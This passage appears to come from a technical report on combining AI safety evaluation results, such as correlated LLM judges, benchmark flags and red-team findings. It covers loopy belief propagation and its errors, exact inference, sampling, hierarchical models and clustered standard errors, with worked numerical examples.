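A typical judge flags 67% of harmful answers and 25% of harmless ones. Naive pooling uses only these two rates, so when 7% of the judges flag an answer, it classifies the answer as harmless because 7% is closer to 25% than to 67%. It therefore misses 30% of the harmful answers, and adding judges doesn't help. The correct rule identifies these answers as harmful because, in this model, more judges would have flagged a harmless one. Real judges probably pass many harmless answers unanimously, so an evaluator couldn't treat so few flags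 as a sign of harm.

The experiments used six models as judges: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, gpt-oss-120b, two Llama 4 models and DeepSeek-R1. They decided whether a passage answers a question, whether an online comment is toxic, and whether a summary is factually correct. The methods learned from these verdicts without using the true labels. The accuracies are averages over 20 trials.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising, same couplings for both labels | Ising, different couplings |
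|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Toxicity | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Summaries | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The toxicity task is the closest of these to a safety evaluation. Its test set has 1,000 comments from each of four bands, defined by the share of human annotators who called a comment toxic. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of them did. Annotators were quite divided on the comments in two of the bands, which probably lowers every method's score. The gain of 7 points over a weighted vote is still large, and similar gains on the other two tasks make it more convincing. However, the researchers tuned the settings by hand "for best performance", which may have helped the more complex models most.

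None of these experiments tested loopy belief propagation. The paper's algorithm alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the model, and the paper only lists loopy belief propagation as one way to do the first step. The experiments used pseudo-likelihood, which replaces the probability of all the verdicts together with a product of each verdict's probability given the others. This avoids summing over every possible set of verdicts, but with six judges that sum has only 64 terms, so exact inference would also have been easy.

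Pseudo-likelihood may also exaggerate agreement, because the coupling between two judges enters the product twice, once for each judge. The accuracies don't measure whether this made the probabilities too extreme. The paper recommends checking calibration on a small labelled set, which an evaluator would need to do to use the pooled probability.

Berti-Equille found no such gains when testing rival methods on the 13 agents. A mean-field version of the Ising approach scored 0.620 on MMLU, about the same as majority vote. *CARE*, which models the judges' shared biases as hidden variables, scored 0.580 on MMLU and 0.683 on TruthfulQA. It was the best aggregator on TruthfulQA, but not significantly better than majority vote. These comparisons may understate both methods' performance. The original Ising method handles only yes-or-no labels, so Berti-Equille substituted a different version. *CARE*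 had to treat each answer option as a separate yes-or-no item, and it did slightly worse than majority vote even on simulated independent agents.

In the *CARE* test, some of the agents gave identical answers, which made their correlation matrix impossible to invert. As a result, the published program failed on 341 of 520 attempts on MMLU and on every attempt on the other benchmarks. Berti-Equille got it to run by adding a small constant to the matrix's diagonal. Several judges built from one model could easily cause the same failure in a safety evaluation.

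### Messages between language models

*From Talking Words to Sharing Thoughts* sends messages around a dense graph, but they differ from belief propagation messages. Each model starts with a probability for every possible answer. When the models disagree, several "checks" each send every model a weighted average of the other models' probabilities. For example, one check gives more weight to models that did well on the subject in the past, and another to models with a clear favourite answer.

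Each model then updates its belief:

$$\log b_i^{\text{new}} = \log b_i^{\text{original}} + \alpha_i \sum_f \log m_{f\to i}$$

Here $m_{f \to i}$ is the message from check f to model i. The paper calls $\alpha_i$ a damping factor. It is near 0 for a confident model with a strong record and near 1 for a weak or uncertain one. Unlike ordinary damping, this factor changes the fixed points, because it permanently limits how far the other models can shift a model's belief. Each update starts from the original belief, so the shifts don't accumulate over many rounds.

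It doesn't prevent double counting within a round. In most cases of disagreement, five checks are active, and all of them draw on the same few models. Suppose there are two possible answers and three models with equally good records. One model puts 50% on each answer, and the other two each put 70% on answer A. The first model is the least confident, so its α is above 2/3. In the first round it receives five messages that all put A at 70%, and the update multiplies them as if they were independent evidence. Its belief in A rises from 50% to at least 94%, well above the other models' 70%.

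This may not hurt accuracy, because A is the favourite at either 70% or 94%. The full method scored 79.8% on MMLU, compared with 73.5% for a majority vote over the original beliefs and 77.6% for the best single model. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 43.6% and the majority vote scored 37.3%. It also used over 97% fewer tokens than systems in which the models debate in text.

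It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the messages. On MMLU, a majority vote over the updated beliefs scored 76.2%, so the messages added 2.7 points. The remaining 3.6 points came from replacing the vote with an average weighted by the models' past performance. The paper doesn't report a score for the weighted average of the original beliefs, which might have done nearly as well. Keeping only one of the checks, whichever it was, lowered the MMLU score by less than a point, as one would expect if the checks mostly repeat the same information.

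The paper also shows that adding weak sources to a vote can make it less accurate. Suppose the best of three models is right 80% of the time and all three make independent errors. A majority vote is worse than the best model alone if the other two are each right less than about 67% of the time. Correlated errors would change that threshold, but weak models could still make the vote worse than the best model.

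### Linked criteria in a grading rubric

Lv and colleagues provide the nearest thing to a measurement of cycle error on AI judgements, although they don't describe it that way. Their method scores an LLM's answer against a rubric, a list of linked criteria worth different numbers of points. An answer shouldn't get full credit for its use of evidence, for instance, if the facts are wrong. An LLM judge first gives each criterion i a score $p_i$ between 0 and 1, and the method then discounts it according to the criteria j that it depends on:

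$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_j \big(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

The adjusted probability is $\hat q_i$, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of the score that criterion i keeps if criterion j fails. The calculation starts with the criteria that depend on no others, then moves to the criteria that depend on those. If two criteria depended on each other, neither could be calculated first, so the program that builds the graph deletes redundant or low-priority links until no cycles remain.

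Deleting those links doesn't turn the graph into a tree. Suppose B and C both depend on A, and D depends on both B and C. No criterion depends on itself, but the factor graph has a cycle through A, B, D's factor and C. The formula treats B and C as independent although both depend on A.

Suppose, as an invented example, that A has a score of 0.5, the other three criteria each have a score of 0.9, and each link removes all credit if the earlier criterion fails. B and C then each have a probability of 0.45, so the formula gives D a probability of 0.9 × 0.45² = 0.18. But B and C usually succeed or fail together, so the exact probability is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.36.

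Lv and colleagues call this a mean-field approximation, but loopy belief propagation would give exactly the same numbers here. The judge's scores set the factors, and no criterion's outcome is observed, so messages from later criteria back to earlier ones carry no information. The remaining messages, from earlier criteria to later ones, follow the formula above.

The formula's probabilities differed from the exact ones by 0.0068 on average across 5,000 pairs of graphs and responses from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. The final scores differed from the exact scores by 0.0042 and had a correlation of 0.997 with them. The errors were smaller on two benchmarks with smaller rubrics, for writing and legal reasoning.

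These figures are encouraging, but the graphs were easy. A HealthBench rubric has about 11 criteria and 11 links, so it is usually close to a tree. Of the criteria that depend on others, about 70% depend on only one, and the formula adds no error of its own for those. The average over all criteria therefore understates the error at the points where cycles close.

Pooling safety results is also harder because an evaluator observes the flags and has to reason back to the hazard and the judge that might have caused them. Messages then travel in both directions and, unlike in the rubric calculation, evidence can return to where it started, as it did with several flags from one judge.

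The method improved training when Lv and colleagues used its rubric scores as rewards for two language models. The average benchmark score was 72.6 for one model and 73.9 for the other, compared with 66.4 and 66.6 when the reward simply added up the points. The structure of the graph mattered, since the real graph gave a score of 62.9 on HealthBench, compared with 56.7 for no links and 55.8 for random links. Strict rules that removed all credit whenever a required criterion failed gave 54.6, probably because they turned the judge's small errors into large ones. Lv and colleagues note that their scores "need not be calibrated probabilities", which is fine for a reward because it mainly has to rank answers correctly.

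### Alarms from bug-finding tools

Program analysis is a harder test of real loopy belief propagation. Tools that search code for bugs produce many false alarms, which are often related because one mistaken assumption about the program can cause several. The tool Bingo turns the chains of reasoning behind the alarms into a probability model and uses loopy belief propagation to estimate which alarms are real. A developer inspects the top alarm and reports whether it is a real bug, and Bingo then updates the probabilities of all the others. Another tool, SmartFL, uses the results of running a program to estimate which parts of the code are faulty.

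These tools use much larger graphs than a safety evaluator is likely to need. In Feng and Zhang's tests, the average Bingo graph had 62,000 variables and the average SmartFL graph had 258,000. The messages converged within 500 rounds on 190 of the 194 SmartFL graphs but failed to converge on most of the Bingo graphs. Since the SmartFL graphs were larger on average, size alone is a poor guide to whether the algorithm will converge.

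When the messages don't settle, the order of the updates can matter a great deal. Feng and Zhang compared programs that update Bingo's messages one after another, in a fixed order, with a program that updates them all at once. The table shows how many alarms a developer would have to inspect to find all the real bugs:

| Program analysed | In sequence (older software) | In sequence (Feng and Zhang's software) | All at once |
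|---|---|---|---|
| weblech | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| hedc | 87 | 87 | 152 |
| luindex | 17 | 17 | 62 |
| jspider | 26 | 20 | 196 |
| avrora | 900 | 885 | 926 |
| xalan | 126 | 141 | 868 |
| sunflow | 829 | 825 | out of memory |
| ftp | 92 | 95 | 430 |

On average, simultaneous updates nearly tripled the number of inspections. Feng and Zhang attribute this mainly to stronger oscillation. The programs also had slightly different stopping rules, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

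The two sequential programs use the same update rules in the same order, and Feng and Zhang attribute the differences in results mostly to rounding errors. For xalan, one program produced 3,110 pairs in which a false alarm ranked above a real one, and the other produced 3,890. On graphs like these, rounding in the last decimal places can visibly change the results. Both programs used one fixed order, so the comparison doesn't show how much a different order would change the ranking.

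Bingo can still be useful when its messages don't converge, because it only needs to rank real bugs near the top of the list. The number of inspections and the count of misranked pairs don't measure whether alarms with a probability of 0.9 are real nine times out of ten. Bingo also receives the correct answer for each alarm the developer inspects, so it can correct its ranking along the way. A safety evaluator could use loopy belief propagation to choose which suspected hazard to investigate next. Using it to decide whether to release a model would be much riskier, because the evaluator may not find out whether its estimates were right until after the release.

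## How can an evaluator detect an unreliable estimate, and what can be used instead?

An evaluator can catch many bad estimates by running the algorithm a few more times. However, almost all the checks test the calculation, not the graph, so a perfect calculation on a graph that omits a shared judge would pass them. Many evaluation graphs are small enough for exact inference, which makes the checks on the calculation unnecessary.

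### Running the algorithm again

The easiest check is to rerun the algorithm from different starting messages and with a different update order. If the runs give different answers, at most one of them is right. With five flags from one judge, two runs are enough to reveal the problem. Updating the messages to the hazard first gives an estimate of 0.944, while updating the messages to the judge first gives 0.425.

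Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence. In the earlier example where 1% of models have the hazard and 5% of judges over-flag, every run gives a hazard probability of 1.8%, but the exact probability is 17.2%.

An evaluator can record how fast the messages settle without extra work. If the graph has a single cycle of yes-or-no variables, the evaluator can use this speed to calculate the error and correct it exactly. On other graphs, slow convergence is a warning, but an estimate isn't necessarily accurate just because the messages settle quickly. With five flags and a red-team finding, they settled quickly on a belief that was 10 points too high.

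### Copying a result

An evaluator can also test the estimate by adding an exact copy of one result, plus a variable for everything the result and its copy have in common. The copy is certain to match the original, so it doesn't change the exact probability. If the estimate changes, the algorithm is counting the same evidence twice.

The earlier test flags 80% of hazardous models and 10% of harmless ones, so one flag raises the probability of a hazard from 0.2 to 0.667. The shared variable S can describe how the test treats this model. With probability 0.1 the test flags it whether or not the hazard is real, with probability 0.7 it flags it only if the hazard is real, and with probability 0.2 it never flags it. These probabilities give the same 80% and 10% flag rates, and H and S together determine both the flag and its copy.

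With the copy added, the exact probability is still 0.667, but loopy belief propagation gives 0.854, because the two flags now form a cycle through H and S. Leaving S out and treating the copy as independent would give 0.941.

The shift shows how badly the algorithm handles this kind of overlap, which matters if the real graph has similar overlaps. Its size doesn't measure the error in the original estimate, which was exact in this case, because the copy creates a new cycle. The shift also depends on how the evaluator draws the overlap. If the original and the copy both attach to a single variable for the test's verdict, as the two cipher reports attached to one weakness, there is no cycle and the estimate doesn't move.

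### Comparing with exact answers on part of the graph

The evaluator can also cut out a small part of the graph, compute its exact probabilities, and compare them with the loopy ones. This measures real errors, but their size depends on which part is chosen. With only two of the judge's flags, the loopy belief is 0.577 and the exact probability is 0.553, an error of about 2 points. With four, the error is 11 points. The test part should therefore include the variables that share the most results. Even then, the comparison can't detect errors from longer cycles that pass through the rest of the graph.

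### Simulating evaluations

A more thorough check is to simulate complete evaluations from the model. The program draws a value for every unknown, generates results from those values, and runs the algorithm on the results alone. The evaluator then checks whether hazards to which the algorithm gave a 90% probability were real about 90% of the time. A thousand such cases are enough to estimate the true rate to within about two percentage points.

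In the running example with five benchmarks, the judge flags all five in about 13% of simulations. When the algorithm updates the hazard first, it puts the probability of a hazard at 94% in each of these cases, but the hazard is real in only 59% of them. Grouping cases by the stated probability matters because errors in opposite directions can cancel in an overall average. Rare hazards require many simulations, since with a prior of 0.001, 100,000 simulations contain only about 100 hazardous models.

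Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals*, applied the same idea to error bars. They drew true accuracies at random, simulated 80,000 small evaluations in each experiment, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. Intervals based on the usual Gaussian formula contained it much less often than they should have.

This check can't detect a wrong graph, because the simulated evaluations come from the same graph. If an evaluator simulated from a model without the shared judge, naive pooling would look calibrated. Its 99.1% estimate after five flags would be right in 99.1% of the simulated cases, because none of the simulated judges would have a bias that affected several benchmarks.

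### Looking for leftover correlation

A wrong graph can leave some of the correlation between results unexplained. If the graph includes every shared cause, two results should be independent once all their causes are known. To test this on benchmark questions, evaluators fit a model to the answers of many LLMs, subtract each predicted pass probability from the actual result, and correlate the differences for each pair of questions. This correlation, known as Yen's Q3, should be near zero.

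Some leftover correlation will appear by chance, so the test needs a threshold. An evaluator can set one by simulating data in which independence holds and seeing how large the correlations get. A simulated threshold is better than a fixed cut-off because it accounts for the number of questions and responses.

The evidence from benchmarks is mixed. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found average leftover correlations close to zero, but on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, about 1% of question pairs had leftover correlations above 0.20, a common threshold for dependence. A benchmark with 1,000 questions has about 500,000 pairs, so 1% would be 5,000 pairs. These would matter most if they all involved the same few templates.

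Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six structures using data from over 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. One structure had a single general ability, and another had a separate ability for each benchmark. All six left significant correlation unexplained. They located it using modification indices, which estimate how much the fit would improve if the structure allowed a direct link between two questions. An evaluator could use these to decide where to add a shared cause. They also warn that many leaderboard entries are variants of a few base models, so 4,000 entries provide far fewer than 4,000 independent tests of a structure.

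A graph with one general safety variable would fail this kind of check for safety benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a one-variable model of their eight benchmarks had a misfit score of 0.32, where zero is a perfect fit. On another measure, where the conventional minimum is 0.95, a two-variable model scored 0.88 and a three-variable model scored 0.97.

Checking for leftover correlation can miss serious biases. If one judge grades every model and is equally harsh on all of them, its harshness produces no correlation because it doesn't vary between models. A bias that affects every test of a hazard is also hard to detect, because it will be included in the fitted model's estimate of the hazard. Detecting either bias requires outside evidence, such as human labels or models with a known flaw.

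### Exact inference by merging variables

The running example doesn't need any message passing. It has two unknowns, and therefore four joint states, however many benchmarks the judge flags. For five flags:

| Hazard real (H) | Judge over-flags (J) | Prior × probability of five flags |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.000006 |
| yes | no | 0.052429 |
| no | yes | 0.052429 |
| yes | yes | 0.023620 |

The rows with a real hazard add up to 0.076049, and the total is 0.128484, which gives the exact probability of 0.592.

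Larger graphs need a more economical method, which removes one unknown at a time. To remove an unknown, the program multiplies all the factors that touch it and sums over its values. This leaves a new factor that joins the unknown's neighbours. The earlier graph with two hazards, seven results and three cycles shows how this works:

1. J₂, the second judge, appears only in its prior and in benchmark 4. Removing it leaves a factor on H₂ alone.
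2. V, the cipher weakness, has two neighbours, H₁ and the attack tool M. Removing it takes a table over V, H₁ and M, with eight entries.
3. J₁, the first judge, has two neighbours, H₁ and H₂. Removing it takes another eight-entry table.
4. The remaining unknowns are H₁, H₂ and M, which fit in a third table with eight entries.

Listing every combination of the six unknowns would take 64 rows. A junction tree arranges the tables from these steps as the nodes of a tree, connecting tables that share variables. Messages then pass between whole tables instead of single variables. The tree has no cycles, so one pass in each direction gives the exact marginal of every unknown.

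The computation needed depends on the size of the largest table, which depends on the order in which variables are removed. A graph's treewidth is one less than the number of variables in the largest table under the best possible order, so it is 2 here. For yes-or-no variables and a treewidth of w, the largest table has 2^(w+1) entries. A treewidth of 20 means about 2.1 million entries, which take up roughly 17 megabytes at eight bytes each, so an ordinary laptop can handle them easily. At a treewidth of 30, the table takes about 17 gigabytes, and at 40 it is too large to be practical. Finding the best order is hard for large graphs, but removing the variable with the fewest neighbours at each step often works well.

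Treewidth can stay low even when a graph has hundreds of variables. If each benchmark has its own judge and its own hidden causes, adding benchmarks adds tables but doesn't make any of them larger. Treewidth becomes a problem in dense graphs, such as one with 30 judges who each grade 30 benchmarks.

### Exact inference by fixing a few variables

A program can also get exact answers by fixing the value of a variable, which cuts every cycle that passes through it. The program runs belief propagation on what remains, once for each possible value, then averages the answers, weighting each by the probability of that value given the evidence.

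In the five-flag example, the probability of a hazard is 0.9999 if the judge is sound and 0.311 if it over-flags. The probability of five flags is 0.066 with a sound judge and 0.380 with an over-flagging one. Multiplying these by the priors of 0.8 and 0.2 and rescaling gives weights of 0.408 and 0.592. The weighted average probability of a hazard is 0.408 × 0.9999 + 0.592 × 0.311 = 0.592, as before.

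The number of runs doubles with each yes-or-no variable the program fixes, but each run needs very little memory. In the graph with two hazards, fixing H₁ breaks all three cycles, so two runs are enough. In the graph with nine judges and ten benchmarks, fixing the judges leaves a tree, so 512 runs give the exact answer even though the graph has 81 independent cycles.

For numerical scores with Gaussian errors, feedback message passing uses the same idea with much less computation. It sets aside a few "feedback" variables whose removal breaks all the cycles and runs belief propagation on the rest. It then solves a small matrix problem for the feedback variables and runs belief propagation again with the corrected values. The resulting means and variances are exact. With k feedback variables, the computation grows roughly with k² instead of 2^k. If the evaluator sets aside too few variables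 to break every cycle, some of the variances will be wrong.

### Methods that handle short cycles exactly

If a graph is too large for exact inference, several methods can reduce the error by doing more computation around the cycles. One is generalised belief propagation, which passes messages between groups of variables, called regions. It handles cycles inside a region correctly, but cycles that cross several regions still cause errors. The computation required grows exponentially with the size of the regions, and accuracy is not guaranteed in general unless the regions form a junction tree.

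Choosing the regions is difficult. *Belief propagation for networks with loops* (Kirkley, Cantwell and Newman, 2020) quotes a description of it as "more of an art than a science". The paper's own method automatically builds a neighbourhood for each variable, containing its neighbours and every path of up to r links between them. The algorithm sums over all combinations of values inside a neighbourhood and passes messages only between neighbourhoods. Setting r to 0 gives ordinary belief propagation, while setting it to 1 handles triangles correctly, so the method would give the exact value of 0.70 for the triangle of flaws.

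The method is exact if no primitive cycle has more than r + 2 links. A cycle from a variable is primitive if at least one of its links is on no shorter cycle from the same variable. Kirkley and colleagues tested the method on an artificial network of 9,447 variables, built to have only short and very long cycles. With r = 2, it came close to the results of direct sampling and took about a hundredth of the time. On a real power-grid network, ordinary belief propagation did poorly, but the method came close to the sampling results with r = 3 or 4.

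The original version only allows factors that join two variables, so it can't include a red-team report with three possible causes. *Belief propagation for general graphical models with loops* (Hack, Mendl and Paler, 2024) extends it to factors that join any number of variables.

The method works best on networks that are dense locally but sparse overall, but a safety evaluation often has one hazard that connects to everything. In the graph with nine judges and ten benchmarks, the hazard's neighbours are the ten benchmark variables, and every judge lies on a two-link path between two of them. With r = 2, the hazard's neighbourhood is therefore the whole graph, so the method has to sum over about a million combinations. Kirkley and colleagues suggest sampling inside neighbourhoods that are too large to sum over.

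Loop-corrected belief propagation, another method from Mooij and Kappen, corrects for dependence between the messages that arrive at a variable. It temporarily removes the variable, estimates how strongly its neighbours are still related through the rest of the graph, and adjusts the messages accordingly. In the triangle, removing A leaves B and C connected by a 9 to 1 factor, which shows that their messages to A largely repeat each other. Removing any variable from a single cycle leaves a tree, so the estimate is exact in that case. In general, the method needs a table over all of a variable's neighbours, which is impractical for a hazard with 30 of them. Another kind of loop correction starts from the ordinary belief propagation answer and adds terms for the cycles, but Kirkley and colleagues note that it gets less accurate as the number of cycles grows.

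### Methods that change the messages

Tree-reweighted belief propagation keeps the ordinary graph but discounts the messages, using weights based on spanning trees, which are sets of links that connect every variable without forming a cycle. The triangle has three spanning trees, and each link is in two of them, so each link gets a weight of 2/3. Before discounting the messages, the algorithm strengthens the couplings to compensate for these weights. The reweighting makes the free energy bowl-shaped, so there is only one possible answer. The method also gives an upper bound on the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1, but it does not guarantee accurate marginals.

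The table compares it with ordinary loopy belief propagation on examples from earlier sections, using equal weights for all the links in each graph:

| Example | Exact | Ordinary | Tree-reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle of flaws, all factors 9 to 1 for agreement | 0.700 | 0.902 | 0.696 |
| Same triangle, one factor favouring disagreement | 0.700 | 0.570 | 0.535 |
| Five fully linked flaws, 3 to 1 for agreement | 0.510 | about 0.98 | 0.509 |
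| Five flags from one judge | 0.592 | 0.944, 0.727 or 0.425 | 0.592 |

Tree-reweighting nearly removes the error in three of the four cases. In the case with five flag factors, every spanning tree contains exactly one of them, so the method becomes equivalent to merging them. In the triangle with conflicting couplings, however, it is less accurate than the ordinary algorithm. An evaluator whose results conflict shouldn't assume that a single stable answer is accurate.

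Circular belief propagation learns how much to discount. Bouttier, Jardri and Denève (2024), in *Circular Belief Propagation for Approximate Probabilistic Inference*, define it for yes-or-no variables as follows:

$$M_{i\to j} = f\big(B_i - \alpha_{ij}M_{j\to i},\; \beta_{ij}J_{ij}\big), \qquad B_i = \kappa_i\Big(\sum_j M_{j\to i} + \gamma_i E_i\Big)$$

$M_{i \to j}$ is the message from variable i to variable j, $B_i$ is the belief in i, and $E_i$ is the direct evidence about i, all measured as half the log-odds. $J_{ij}$ is the coupling between i and j, and f is the ordinary rule for passing a message through it. If all four Greek parameters are 1, this is ordinary belief propagation, which subtracts exactly the message that j sent to i. The new algorithm can use α to subtract more or less than that message, to cancel evidence that returned by a longer route, and κ to shrink beliefs that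 the cycles have inflated.

Bouttier and colleagues tested circular belief propagation on random graphs with nine variables and both kinds of coupling. For each graph, they trained the parameters on 200 sets of evidence, using exact marginals as the target, and tested them on 100 new sets. Ordinary belief propagation did well on the sparsest graphs, where any two variables were linked with probability 0.2, but failed badly on some graphs once that probability reached 0.3. Circular belief propagation stayed accurate even when every variable was linked to every other.

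It also did much better than tree-reweighted belief propagation and a double-loop algorithm that always converges to a minimum of the Bethe free energy. Loop-corrected belief propagation was more accurate on sparse graphs and about equally accurate on dense ones. The double-loop result fits the earlier examples, where forcing convergence didn't remove the error.

Some choice of α and κ provably makes circular belief propagation converge for any evidence. But training α and κ on exact marginals requires a graph where exact inference is feasible, and the learned values apply only to the couplings they were trained on. An evaluator who can compute the training targets could usually compute the answer directly. Circular belief propagation would make more sense for someone who had to rerun one fixed graph thousands of times. A second training method needs no exact marginals and works on larger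 graphs, including a 784-variable graph for removing noise from images, but it is less accurate.

### Sampling

Sampling simulates the unknowns instead of passing messages. In the simplest version, Gibbs sampling, a program starts with a value for every unknown and repeatedly redraws each one from its probability given all the others. The program then estimates the probability that the hazard is real as the share of samples in which it is. As the number of samples grows, this estimate converges to the exact answer regardless of the graph's cycles, which none of the message-passing approximations can guarantee.

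The number of samples needed can be large. Estimating a probability of 1% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 10,000 independent samples, and successive samples are usually not independent. In the earlier example with four flags and priors of 1% for both the hazard and the over-flagging judge, a Gibbs sampler moves from one explanation to the other in only about 4% of rounds, so most samples nearly repeat the one before. On a larger graph, a sampler could stay with one explanation for the whole run, and its output would not show that another exists.

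As in the restart check, the standard safeguard is to run several samplers from different starting points. The evaluator then compares how much the samplers differ from one another with how much each varies over time. A statistic called R-hat summarises this comparison and should be close to 1. Agreement still doesn't prove that the answer is right, since all the samplers could miss the same explanation, but sampling becomes more accurate the longer it runs, which isn't true of loopy belief propagation.

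### Hierarchical models

Evaluators already use sampling to fit hierarchical Bayesian models, which group related results and estimate each group's average along with the overall average. Estimates for groups with little data also draw on data from the other groups. These models are also factor graphs, in which the group variables are shared causes of the results, but statisticians normally fit them by sampling.

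The most prominent use of hierarchical models in AI evaluation is *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. *HiBayES* provides software for these models, together with checks such as R-hat. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average over all questions would be about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical estimate is midway between the two groups' scores, and its interval is wide enough to include both.

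A hierarchical model can also include the judges. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* presents a statistical framework that assesses the reliability of LLM judges while answering the evaluator's main question. A factor graph with a variable for each judge would do something similar.

Hierarchical models can also detect overlap between test questions. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped prompts by text similarity and gave every prompt in a group the same success probability. They tested this on four sets of attack prompts and two small language models, running each prompt 25 times. Treating the prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

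The correction can change a comparison between models. On one set of attacks, the plain averages for two models were 0.31 and 0.21, while the estimates with grouping were 0.26 and 0.24. This is partly because the method gives every group equal weight, so 20 versions of one attack together count as much as a single unusual attack. Equal weighting makes sense if the evaluator wants to know how many kinds of attack work, but not if real attackers would mostly use the common kind.

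These models usually estimate a performance level, but the goal of pooling is to estimate the probability of a hazard. An evaluator would still have to specify what performance to expect from hazardous and harmless AI models.

### Clustered standard errors

If the evaluator only needs an error bar for an average score, clustered standard errors are simpler. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends them for questions that come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage:

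$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs}} d_i\,d_j$$

SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of questions, and $d_i$ is the score on question i minus the average score. The sum covers every pair of questions in the same group. The extra term is positive when answers in the same group tend to be right or wrong together. If answers within each group always match, the formula counts each group as one observation.

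On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The 9,622 questions therefore give about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. On another reading test, the clustered error was only 10% larger than the ordinary one, so the number of questions per passage isn't enough to predict the correction.

The formula for clustered error bars needs many groups. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that these error bars were still too unreliable on small evaluations, and they recommend a Bayesian model of the groups instead. The formula fails completely when one judge grades everything, because all the scores are then in one group and their deviations from the average sum to zero. The calculated error is therefore almost exactly zero, even though the shared uncertainty is at its greatest.

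### Down-weighting related results

Down-weighting reduces the influence of results that repeat one another, so that k copies of a result count as about one. Suppose three judges are equally accurate, but two have errors with a correlation of 0.9, while the third's errors are independent. The most precise weighted average gives the related judges 26% each and the third 49%, so the pair together counts for little more than the third judge alone.

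Estimating such weights takes labelled answers. *JudgeMoE* (2026) compares its method with a baseline that computes weights from the judges' errors on a labelled validation set, and finds that this baseline is the strongest of the methods that use the same weights for every answer. Grouping judges by developer needs no labels, but it can be a poor guide to which judges make similar errors. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, errors had a correlation of about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and each of the three most similar pairs contained judges from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of judges from about 2.2 to 1.9, because the best judges made mistakes on the same hard items.

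Weighting the judges better also can't add evidence that they lack. On the same data, weighting judges by their measured accuracy raised the panel's accuracy only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Dawid and Skene's method lowered it to 70.7%.

### Choosing a method

For the probability of a hazard, the size of the graph should decide first, because exact inference works at any coupling strength:

| Graph | Couplings | Method |
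|---|---|---|
| Treewidth up to about 20 | Any | Exact inference by merging variables |
| Larger, but a tree once about 15 variables or fewer are fixed | Any | Fix those variables and average the runs |
| Larger, with mostly short, local cycles | Any | Kirkley and colleagues' method, or its extension |
| Larger and dense | Weak | Loopy belief propagation, with all the checks above |
| Larger and dense | Strong | Sampling from several starting points |

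If all the results are numbers with roughly Gaussian errors, inverting the precision matrix is simpler than any of these. "Weak" should mean well below Mooij and Kappen's limit for a guaranteed single answer. In a dense graph, that limit is so low that useful safety tests usually exceed it, so sampling is usually needed.

The available labels determine how far to trust the result, whichever method produced it. An evaluator who has never compared the judge with human labels or known models should report a range of probabilities. After five flags, the exact probability of the hazard is 0.84 if 5% of judges over-flag and 0.45 if 40% do. That difference is larger than most errors from approximate inference in these examples.

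Knowing the true label of even one model can help a lot. Suppose the evaluator runs one more benchmark, graded by the same judge, on a model known to be harmless. With the original priors, a pass would raise the probability that the first model is hazardous from 0.592 to 0.832, and a flag would lower it to 0.365.
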